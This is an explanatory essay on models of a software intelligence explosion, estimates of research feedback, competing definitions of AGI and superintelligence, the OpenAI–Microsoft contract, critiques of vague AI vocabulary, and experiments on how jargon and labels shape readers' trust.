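Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain why with a simple model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

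Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps taking 50% more papers than the last, it will take three quarters as long, and in the model progress becomes infinite after eight months.

A single number, r, covers both cases. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software quality therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research, each doubling also doubles the workforce, which halves the time needed for a given amount of work. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

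In the following table, the first doubling always takes 12 months.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per doubling, relative to the last | 1.41 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Time per doubling, relative to the last | 0.71 times | the same | 2 times |
| Length of the first five doublings, in months | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 |
| Fifth doubling complete after | 34 months | 5 years | 31 years |

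With r = 2, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. With r = 1, the doublings come at a steady pace, so growth is exponential. With r = 0.5, progress slows but does not stop, and after five years the software is about six times as good as at the start.

A fizzle can also be fast at first. In Eth and Davidson's example with r = 0.7, the first doubling takes one month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

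This model produces the same kinds of curve as the equations for exponential and finite-time growth. Software quality x grows at a rate proportional to x raised to the power 2 − 1/r, which is 1.5 when r = 2 and 1 when r = 1. Ord uses the letter r for that power, so a figure of 1.5 in his paper corresponds to r = 2 here.

### What the model leaves out

The model holds the number of chips fixed but puts no limit on experiments, even though AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest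 training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way. Small experiments often predict what will happen at larger scales, and better ways of extrapolating from them would ease the limit.

Training also takes time. The longest runs now last three months or more, but in the r = 2 column the sixth doubling would take only about two months. To keep to that schedule, a lab would have to shorten its training runs or find improvements that need no new run. Both are possible up to a point. Eth and Davidson think training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it.

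Ord goes further and argues that growth almost certainly can't become infinite by a fixed date. Improvement comes in rounds, and he calls the length of a round the generation time. Infinite growth by a fixed date would require infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation time would have to shrink toward zero, and he doesn't think it can. He doesn't find this reassuring, because progress could still speed up dramatically and then settle at a very high rate. His argument also implies that shrinking doubling times are evidence that progress is accelerating, but not that it is heading for a singularity.

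Other limits come from the research itself. If AI cannot do some part of it, that part will limit overall progress once everything else is fast. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls. AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. In that case, Kahn's kind of takeoff could happen without world output ever doubling within four years.

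Some of the omitted factors would make progress faster. Better AI brings in money, which buys more chips. Altman's essay describes this loop as a "flywheel" and adds another, in which robots build more robots and data centers. These loops would speed up progress even if r were below 1, though factories and power plants take years to build.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of the human effort behind it, but both rates are uncertain. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues of how fast AI algorithms become more efficient include threefold and tenfold a year. Staff at the leading labs has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If efficiency triples each year and effort grows as fast as the chip stock, r is 0.9 and progress would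 slow down. If efficiency grows tenfold each year and staff doubles, r is 3.3 and progress would accelerate.

More careful studies also give wide ranges. For software that recognizes images, Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of 1.4 from the research group Epoch AI, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. All of these estimates come from years when researchers had a growing supply of chips. To allow for a fixed supply, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess to between 0.5 and 2.

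A later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), covers computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Its central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the range of uncertainty extends below 1, and Ho and Whitfill stress that the data on both effort and results are poor. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r held steady at those central estimates and nothing else interfered, progress would be ten times as fast as now within about a year and a half of full automation.

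These figures describe a lab where AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback in the partly automated labs of 2026, where r is only one of three factors. The other two are how much research output rises as AI improves, and how much AI's ability rises as algorithms improve. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Because it has been rising, they do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

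The 9% is a rough calculation from speedups that AI engineers have reported. It is weak evidence, but it is the most direct answer so far to whether "the takeoff has started" in the sense of a runaway. As of September 2026, it had not. Chan and colleagues, including Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, agree that the gains had not yet reached the threshold. People inside the two companies therefore endorsed a more modest claim than Altman's.

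Precise formulas can make such estimates look more certain than they are. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a forecast posted on LessWrong, complained that half the inputs to an estimate used in the forecast were guesses by five lab employees.

### What a reporter should ask

When an executive says that takeoff has begun, a reporter should ask what it started from and what it leads to. If the executive says it started from human-level AI, the reporter should ask which test showed that AI had reached that level. If the executive means that AI now helps with AI research, the story should focus on how much it helps, and the headline should not use the word "takeoff".

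When a company uses the term "RSI", a reporter should ask who chose the last important experiment, who ran it and who decided what the result meant. Reporters can't tell this from the share of code that AI writes. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists treating AI research as "just programming" among the common mistakes. It is more useful to ask what share of the company's recent technical advances came from AI, and who decided what counted as an advance.

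A claim that progress is feeding on itself should be backed by figures over time. A reporter can ask how much the company's algorithms improved in each of the past three years, and how much its spending on researchers, experiments and AI labor grew over the same period. Researchers need these figures to estimate r more accurately, and much of the data exists only inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power labs use to run AI as a researcher.

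Readers can also ask how long one full round of improvement takes, from a new model to the better model it helps to build, and whether that time is shrinking. An executive who says the loop is speeding up should be able to say how long the last three rounds took. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier labs to report these times.

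## AGI, superintelligence and the charge of deliberate vagueness

The takeoff Bostrom describes starts when AI reaches roughly human level, which AI companies usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Several groups have formally defined AGI, and one definition, in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, controlled payments worth billions of dollars. The definitions conflict, and people disagree about why. Some scholars argue that companies benefit from keeping such words vague. Others reply that people in AI use them sincerely, or that progress toward human-level AI has no sharp threshold to define.

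### Three definitions

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The definition is inexact because "most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people work or the wages they earn. An AI that did every office job but no nursing or plumbing might meet the definition by one of these measures but not by another.

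Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, replaced the single threshold with a scale of how well a system performs across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A system at the top level, which they equate with superintelligence, outperforms everyone. They thought "competent" came closest to what earlier writers had meant by AGI, but they placed ChatGPT at "emerging", so a low grade of AGI already existed in 2023 on their scale.

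*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

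The equal weights are a choice. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would have scored 44%. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the total, because they show what is missing.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. Under the early terms, its license covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft could therefore have lost access to OpenAI's best work if the board called that work AGI.

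In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition can be assessed using financial figures, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising, earned about $100 billion in 2024.

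OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim, and OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the claim, which explains why they wanted an independent panel. In February 2026, they announced that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", without repeating it.

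Two months later, the companies replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced the amended agreement on April 27 and presented it as a gain in certainty. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft for its customers, concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was gone. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products is no longer exclusive and runs through 2032.

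On September 3, 2026, OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, a technology columnist, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

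The timing fits that suspicion, since Brockman used the word freely four months after it had stopped affecting anyone's payments, but this is weak evidence. Astra was also a stronger model than anything OpenAI had offered before April, and OpenAI had some incentive to make a declaration under the old contract, because a verified one would have saved it money.

### How one system can pass and fail

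The definitions measure different things, so a system can meet one and miss another. The following table applies them to three imaginary systems.

| System | OpenAI's charter | Reported profit test | DeepMind's "competent" level | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising software that can earn $100 billion and does nothing else | Fails | Passes | Fails, because it is narrow | Fails |
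| AI that beats people at most paid work but forms no lasting memories | Passes | Passes if customers pay enough | Unclear, because learning new skills counts | Fails, with 90% at most |
| AI that only matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities and costs more to run than it earns | Fails | Fails | Unclear, because the comparison is with skilled adults | Passes |

The same problem arises with real systems. After the Astra launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and Brockman told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. It assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose goals an AI must work out for itself. Astra scored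 62.7% with the standard software for running the test and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Even someone who accepted this test as the definition of AGI would have to decide which score to use.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, judged Astra "Proto-AGI". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), he saw a major advance in computer use and rapid learning but no public evidence that Astra was better than people at most economically valuable work, which is the charter's test. He also noted that OpenAI had made no official declaration. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) nevertheless reported that, according to OpenAI, Astra had crossed the AGI threshold, and quoted the charter's definition beside the claim. Readers would reasonably conclude that OpenAI had measured Astra against that definition, although Brockman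 had described a feeling about an era.

### Renaming AI "super intelligence"

"Superintelligence" had a fairly stable meaning until September 2026. Writers followed Bostrom in using it for an intellect far better than people in nearly every field, which no existing system was. That month, President Donald Trump began using it for AI in general. He told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", as Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*

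On September 29, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new name covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition includes spam filters, so they count as super intelligence in federal usage.

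That may change, because the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

Trump was open about choosing "super intelligence" for how it sounds. He called "artificial" a "fake word" that made the technology seem like a hoax. Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, links the change of term to worries in Washington and Silicon Valley about public anger over AI and data centers. Huang now calls data centers "superintelligence factories". After saying "AI" by mistake at the White House, he corrected himself and said, "I am going to get good at this." Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In a YouGov poll that Lawler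 cites, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term, while 9% preferred "super intelligence".

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in late November, Altman and Brockman asked AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards before each increase. Their request used "superintelligence" in its older sense, to mean machines much smarter than people. A reader who had learned the word from a federal website could take the request as a plan to restrict all kinds of AI.

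### Strategic polysemy and glosslighting

Researchers have named this technology for effect since the field began. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a proposal to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, partly to set the project apart from cybernetics, the established study of feedback and control. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) see this as an early case of a habit that still shapes AI vocabulary.

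Polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, is usually innocent. "School" can mean a building or the people in it, and the listener can tell which from the context. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic when a speaker benefits from a word being understood in more than one way, for example because investors hear a large claim and experts hear a small one. The speaker need not plan this, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward it. Researchers who sincerely mean the narrow sense can therefore still take part.

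They call this practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker uses a technically redefined word that brings its familiar meaning to mind, and can later deny intending that meaning by pointing to the technical one.

LaCroix and colleagues give "agent" as an example. In everyday life and in philosophy, an agent has goals and intentions, deliberates, and can often be to blame for what happens. In computer science, an agent is a program that turns inputs into outputs, often in a loop and sometimes with a reward signal. LaCroix and colleagues accept that this technical use has a long and legitimate history, but they object to how the word moves between settings. Google, for instance, tells customers that agents "show reasoning, planning, and memory" and have some autonomy to make decisions, learn and adapt. Such descriptions support headlines like "Who's to Blame When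 AI Agents Screw Up?", which suggest that the software itself might be responsible.

If a critic objects that software has no intentions, the company can correctly reply that "agent" only refers to a loop that generates text, calls other programs, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. But the word's familiar meaning attracted the customers, and the company doesn't defend that meaning.

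The example shows how the retreat works, but the narrow description of agents is no longer adequate. LaCroix and colleagues argue that little about "agentic" AI is new except the label, since programmers built loops that call other programs long before language models existed. By 2026, agents could work through tasks that take people many hours, and one had attacked Hugging Face. "A loop that calls other programs" is still accurate, but it omits what the public most needs to know, which is that the software can pursue a goal through many steps without supervision. The familiar meaning is partly right here, and someone who heard only the technical meaning would underestimate the system.

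Leaving intent out of the definition helps critics, who don't have to prove what anyone intended. But it also makes the charge easy to prove, even against physicists, who gave "work" and "force" technical meanings that confuse beginners, though nobody accuses them of manipulation. LaCroix and colleagues would answer that the confusion over AI misleads people on serious matters and mostly benefits the companies. That is a good reply, but it depends on how far readers are misled, and their evidence for that is examples of usage, not measurements. They also claim more than their definition allows when they write that the "end-goal" of both utopian and catastrophic talk is "the accumulation of capital", because an end goal is an intention.

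### Does "singularity" fit?

Glosslighting requires a narrow meaning that the speaker can retreat to. "Singularity" has a narrow meaning in mathematics, but a speaker who retreated to it would be claiming that some quantity in AI becomes infinite or undefined, which is harder to defend than the original remark. People who apply the word to AI use it in several incompatible senses and share no narrow meaning.

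In a footnote, LaCroix and colleagues distinguish their idea from the "empty signifier" of political theory, a word whose meaning has become indeterminate or contested, often so that people with different demands can unite behind it. "Singularity" is closer to an empty signifier. An investor who hopes for enormous growth and a researcher who fears human extinction can agree that the singularity is near without agreeing on what will happen.

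"Empty" is too strong, however, because Good's runaway and Vinge's limit on prediction are both definite ideas. Speakers can move between stronger and weaker versions of them without a technical definition. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this move "motte and bailey" in 2005, after a type of medieval castle whose occupants farmed the pleasant land of the bailey and withdrew to the safe tower on the motte when attacked. A speaker makes a bold claim until someone challenges it, and then defends a modest one. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* opens with a bold line but also describes a gradual curve. He volunteered that modest version in the same essay, which would be odd if he were trying to conceal the difference.

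"AGI" has technical definitions, and Brockman could have cited one when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was declaring AGI. Instead, he called it a "spiritual concept", which is vaguer than the claim he had just made.

| Term | Familiar meaning | Narrower meaning available | Fit with glosslighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Someone who acts on intentions | A language model running in a loop | Good |
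| Recursive self-improvement | A machine that redesigns itself without people | AI tools that help human researchers | Good |
| Super intelligence, in federal usage | A mind far beyond any person's | The existing legal definition of AI | Good, except that Trump openly chose the word for its sound |
| AGI | A machine that can do whatever people can | Several, which conflict | Partial |
| Singularity | A moment when everything changes | None that speakers share | Poor |

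The charge of glosslighting fits "recursive self-improvement" much better than "singularity", because a company can point to real coding tools when someone questions the first term. Critics who accuse Altman of glosslighting over "singularity" are making the wrong charge.

### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes deep hype from ordinary hype. Ordinary hype promises results soon, attracts investors who are afraid of missing out, and often ends in disappointment when the results don't come. Deep hype promises to transform civilization at some undefined point in the future. Nobody can check such a promise now, so it can hold attention and investment for much longer.

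In this account, uncertainty sustains the hype. People are unsure what AGI is, what they would use it for, when it will come, what it would be worth, and how it would affect anything from jobs to human survival. "Sociotechnical fictions" fill these gaps. They are imagined futures that people don't recognize as fiction because scientists and engineers present them. Venture capital firms back companies that lose money today in the hope of huge returns, so they reward founders who can describe such a future well. A broad promise is also hard to disprove. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts it with insulin, which has such a narrow purpose that failure is obvious and hard to recover from. Companies with a broad promise can change direction after a failure and keep their supporters.

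Unlike glosslighting, this explains why so many statements about AGI and the singularity have no date. It fits less well with dated forecasts, such as Altman's for 2026 and 2027, and with the billions of dollars customers pay for what AI already does.

Almost anything an executive says can count as deep hype, since a confident forecast is a promise, an admission of doubt adds uncertainty, and a warning makes the technology sound powerful. Sinha, an editor at Tech Policy Press, similarly argues that utopian hype and panic about rogue machines rely on the same broken metaphors. Critics who classify every warning as promotion can no longer say what a sincere warning would look like, though Sinha may be right about the metaphors.

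### Reasons to think the speakers are sincere

These terms are older than the companies. Good and Vinge had introduced their terms by 1983, and the physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about the dangers of new military technologies. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and many of their founders and early employees had absorbed this literature before the companies had products. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

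Marketing departments did not invent the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence", so the simplest version of the charge is wrong. Writers had already been using them in several ways for decades before the companies adopted them, which explains some of the vagueness. But the age of the terms doesn't settle whether companies now use them vaguely on purpose. Food companies use "natural" to sell things, though the word is much older than their industry.

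Stronger evidence comes from people who ask for limits on their own work. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many such employees own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, and they see more of the technology than outsiders do. However, the signatories asked only for the means to slow down, not an immediate halt, and signing alongside more than a thousand colleagues carries little personal risk.

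Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. The law would also make labs wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

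David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. In his view, talk of superintelligence frightens lawmakers into writing rules that protect the leading companies.

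Sacks has some economic grounds for his view. Testing and paperwork cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a large one, and a government that can block training runs might be more likely to block a newcomer's than those of a company whose staff it already knows. But the proposed wait of two or three months would apply first to whichever lab had the strongest model, and the labs behind it could use that time to catch up, so a company that only wanted to protect its lead would not propose it. Sacks also has his own interests, since venture capitalists invest in the smaller companies that such rules might burden.

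Someone can seek regulatory capture and still be sincere. Amodei could believe that AI may soon become uncontrollable and also prefer the rules that suit Anthropic best. Even if Sacks is right about who would gain, that doesn't mean the danger is invented.

Sincerity doesn't refute LaCroix and colleagues either, because their argument is about how words affect listeners. A researcher who believes that recursive self-improvement is under way can mislead the public with the phrase as thoroughly as a salesman can. The letter and the calls for limits suggest that executives believe what they say, but they don't justify the words executives use.

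### A process with no threshold

Someone could also accept that the speakers are sincere but think it is a mistake to look for a better definition. If AI's many abilities improve gradually and at different rates, there may be no moment at which it becomes AGI. Philosophers have discussed this kind of problem since ancient Greece, using the example of a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap, and the word is still useful without a clear boundary.

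At the Astra launch, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Bauschard defends the idea by comparing it to the smartphone era, which began with phones that lacked many of today's features. He reads "the AGI era" as a historical claim that people can judge only in retrospect, and he thinks Brockman never meant it as a test result.

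The history of the Microsoft contract supports this view. Two companies with excellent lawyers and a lot of money at stake first left it to OpenAI's board to decide when AGI had been reached, then reportedly used a profit figure, then a panel of experts, and finally gave up on AGI as a criterion and set dates instead. People often deal with gradual change by choosing a line they know is arbitrary. Legislators, for example, set the age of adulthood at eighteen because they need a clear line, even though nobody matures overnight.

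However, if the change is gradual, "AGI has arrived" and "We are now in the singularity" are misleading, because both describe crossing a threshold. People who believe progress is gradual could describe it better by giving a level, as Morris and colleagues do, or a list of separate scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. An executive who announces an arrival at a product launch and later explains that there is no such thing has used the idea of a threshold when it was helpful.

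### Evidence that could decide between these views

One way to test whether the vagueness is deliberate is to compare what the same speaker means by the same word in front of different audiences. If the vagueness is strategic, the word should mean something more ambitious in front of customers and investors than in front of courts and regulators. A sincere speaker with a clear idea should mean the same thing everywhere. If the words are vague only because the process is gradual, their meaning may vary, but not according to the audience. A fair study would collect many statements and ask readers to judge the meaning of each one without knowing who first heard it.

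The renaming of AI is a small example. Some company representatives told Lawler that they would say "SI" when they met the president or worked with the federal government, and others did not expect the term to spread beyond those settings. Their vocabulary depends on the audience. Although they did not speak on the record, they explained this frankly, and it looks more like politeness toward a powerful customer than an attempt to mislead. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also switched terms on calls with investors. This is more serious, because investors may take the new word as a claim about what the products can do.

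A reporter can also gather evidence by asking an executive which observation would make them withdraw the claim. Someone with a definite idea can name one and should still accept it a month later. Someone who believes in gradual progress can say how far it has come and what is still missing. A strategic speaker will offer a smaller claim than the headline's, then repeat the large one at the next launch. Follow-up matters because anyone can exaggerate once. Brockman's answer about a "spiritual concept" was a retreat, but a single exchange can't show whether it is part of a pattern.

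The best evidence that speakers believe what they say is a sacrifice they make even when others don't. Amodei's proposed law would bind his rivals as well as Anthropic, and Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on limits. Their companies would have to give something up if these requests succeeded, but they have given up little so far. The labs do have a good reason to act jointly, since one that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful lab.

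A lab that delayed a finished model while its competitors went ahead would provide much stronger evidence. The delay would be even more informative if the lab published the condition for ending it, because the lab would then have to describe, in terms outsiders could check, what it thought it was close to building.

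## Experiments on wording

Whether a term such as "recursive self-improvement" misleads people depends on what they understand when they read it. Critics who accuse AI companies of glosslighting cite examples of usage, but an experiment could test the charge directly. Researchers would write versions of a text that differ only in wording, randomly assign each reader one version, ask what it meant, and compare the answers.

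As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment on "takeoff", "singularity" or "event horizon". The closest evidence comes from experiments on scientific jargon, on labels such as "algorithm" and "AI", and on the questions experts answer when they forecast AI progress.

### Jargon makes reading feel harder

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, tested jargon on 650 American adults. Everyone read three short paragraphs, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Some read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and others read versions with everyday explanations in place of those terms. About half the participants, chosen in a second random split, could see definitions by moving the mouse over an underlined term.

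After each paragraph, participants rated its processing fluency, meaning how easy it felt to take in. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without. That gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, so roughly three quarters of people who read the plain text rated it easier than the average reader rated the jargon version. Defining the jargon made no detectable difference to these ratings, even though the definitions used the same words as the plain version.

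Bullock and colleagues explain this by treating fluency as a feeling separate from comprehension. An unfamiliar word takes effort, and a reader who opens its definition has already made that effort. People then tend to blame the subject for their discomfort, so a technology described in hard words seems less familiar and less safe. In Lab Manager's *Jargon Kills Interest in Science*, Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, calls such words "a signal that tells people that they don't belong".

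In Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, Shulman warned against believing that "if they just define their terms, everything is set". The experiment supports this only for optional pop-up definitions. Readers who ignored the underlined words got no help from the definitions. Bullock and colleagues also did not measure comprehension, so the definitions may have taught people something without making the text feel easier. A journalist who replaces a term or explains it in the sentence itself comes closer to the plain version that worked in the experiment.

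The effect on attitudes was much smaller. Bullock and colleagues estimated it in three steps. Plain wording raised fluency by 0.73 points, each extra point of fluency went with 0.30 points less resistance to the message, and each point less resistance went with 0.51 points less perceived risk. The product is a reduction in perceived risk of 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The gain in support for the technologies was 0.08 points. Bullock and colleagues call the effect on risk large because their model explains 20% of the variation in it, but that figure covers everything in the model, including the association between resistance and risk, which could exist without any jargon. They also acknowledge that their data can't show which variable caused which.

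*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) found that people who read jargon identified less with the science community, which in turn lowered their interest in science and their sense of understanding it. Jargon also made the text harder to process, and again, defining the terms did not fix this. Both papers used the same participants, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

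If these results carry over to AI, jargon should make the public more wary of AI and so be a poor way to sell it. But jargon can also make a weak explanation more appealing. *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025) discusses nine experiments in which Cruz and Lombrozo showed nearly 6,700 people explanations of scientific phenomena. Some explanations were complete, and others were circular, assuming what they were supposed to explain. Each was written both with and without jargon. The jargon had different effects on how readers judged an explanation and how well they understood it.

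If "singularity" just means very fast progress, then "AI is advancing this fast because we are in the singularity" is a circular explanation. It means that AI is advancing fast because it is advancing fast. The problem is easy to see in plain words, but a reader may assume that the technical term supplies a reason.

Plain language could also have drawbacks. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that readers of a text without jargon may overestimate how well they understand the subject and may think the writer less expert.

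### "AI", "algorithm" and "statistical model"

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the name of a system changes what people think of it. In the first experiment, 397 people answered questions about one of ten terms, with no other information about the system. On a five-point scale, they rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable on average (4.01) than "algorithm" (3.74) or "sophisticated statistical model" (3.44), but about as capable as "computer program" (4.10). They also rated AI as more human-like than a computer program (averages of 2.39 and 1.76).

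The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The label made no detectable difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing the system with a person may have led participants to treat every label as "not a human". Still, the result counts against the idea that the word "AI" by itself makes people overestimate what software can do compared with people.

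In the second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. In the other, it assigned him a machine part to check. Langer and colleagues changed only the system's name or replaced the system with a human manager. Participants rated how much they trusted the system or manager to do the job well, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

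| Who or what decides | Trust in judging performance | Trust in assigning work |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

People trusted a "statistical model" 1.19 points more than "artificial intelligence" when the task was judging performance, a gap of almost one standard deviation. With only about 40 people in each group, the true difference could be about 0.7 to 1.7 points. The order partly reversed for assigning work, where "statistical model" came last, and no label was best for every purpose. The task mattered more than the name, as trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher for assigning work than for judging performance.

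The label also determined whether an earlier finding held up. Langer and colleagues took their stories from a study that had used the word "algorithm" and found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager in assigning work. Their results matched that finding for "computer program" and "robot" but contradicted it for "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence".

These experiments predate the release of ChatGPT, and more than three quarters of the participants were from the United Kingdom. People who now use AI every day may associate the word with something quite different.

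### Describing software as if it thinks

Critics of AI marketing often object to verbs such as "think", "know" and "decide". Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether such language increases trust. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drone systems or two tutoring apps, and wrote two short descriptions of each product. One used human-like language, in which the product might decide things, have neurons or tell the user something, and the other described the same functions in plain language. For each pair, participants saw a human-like description of one product and a plain description of the other, assigned at random, and picked the product they would trust more or expect to work better.

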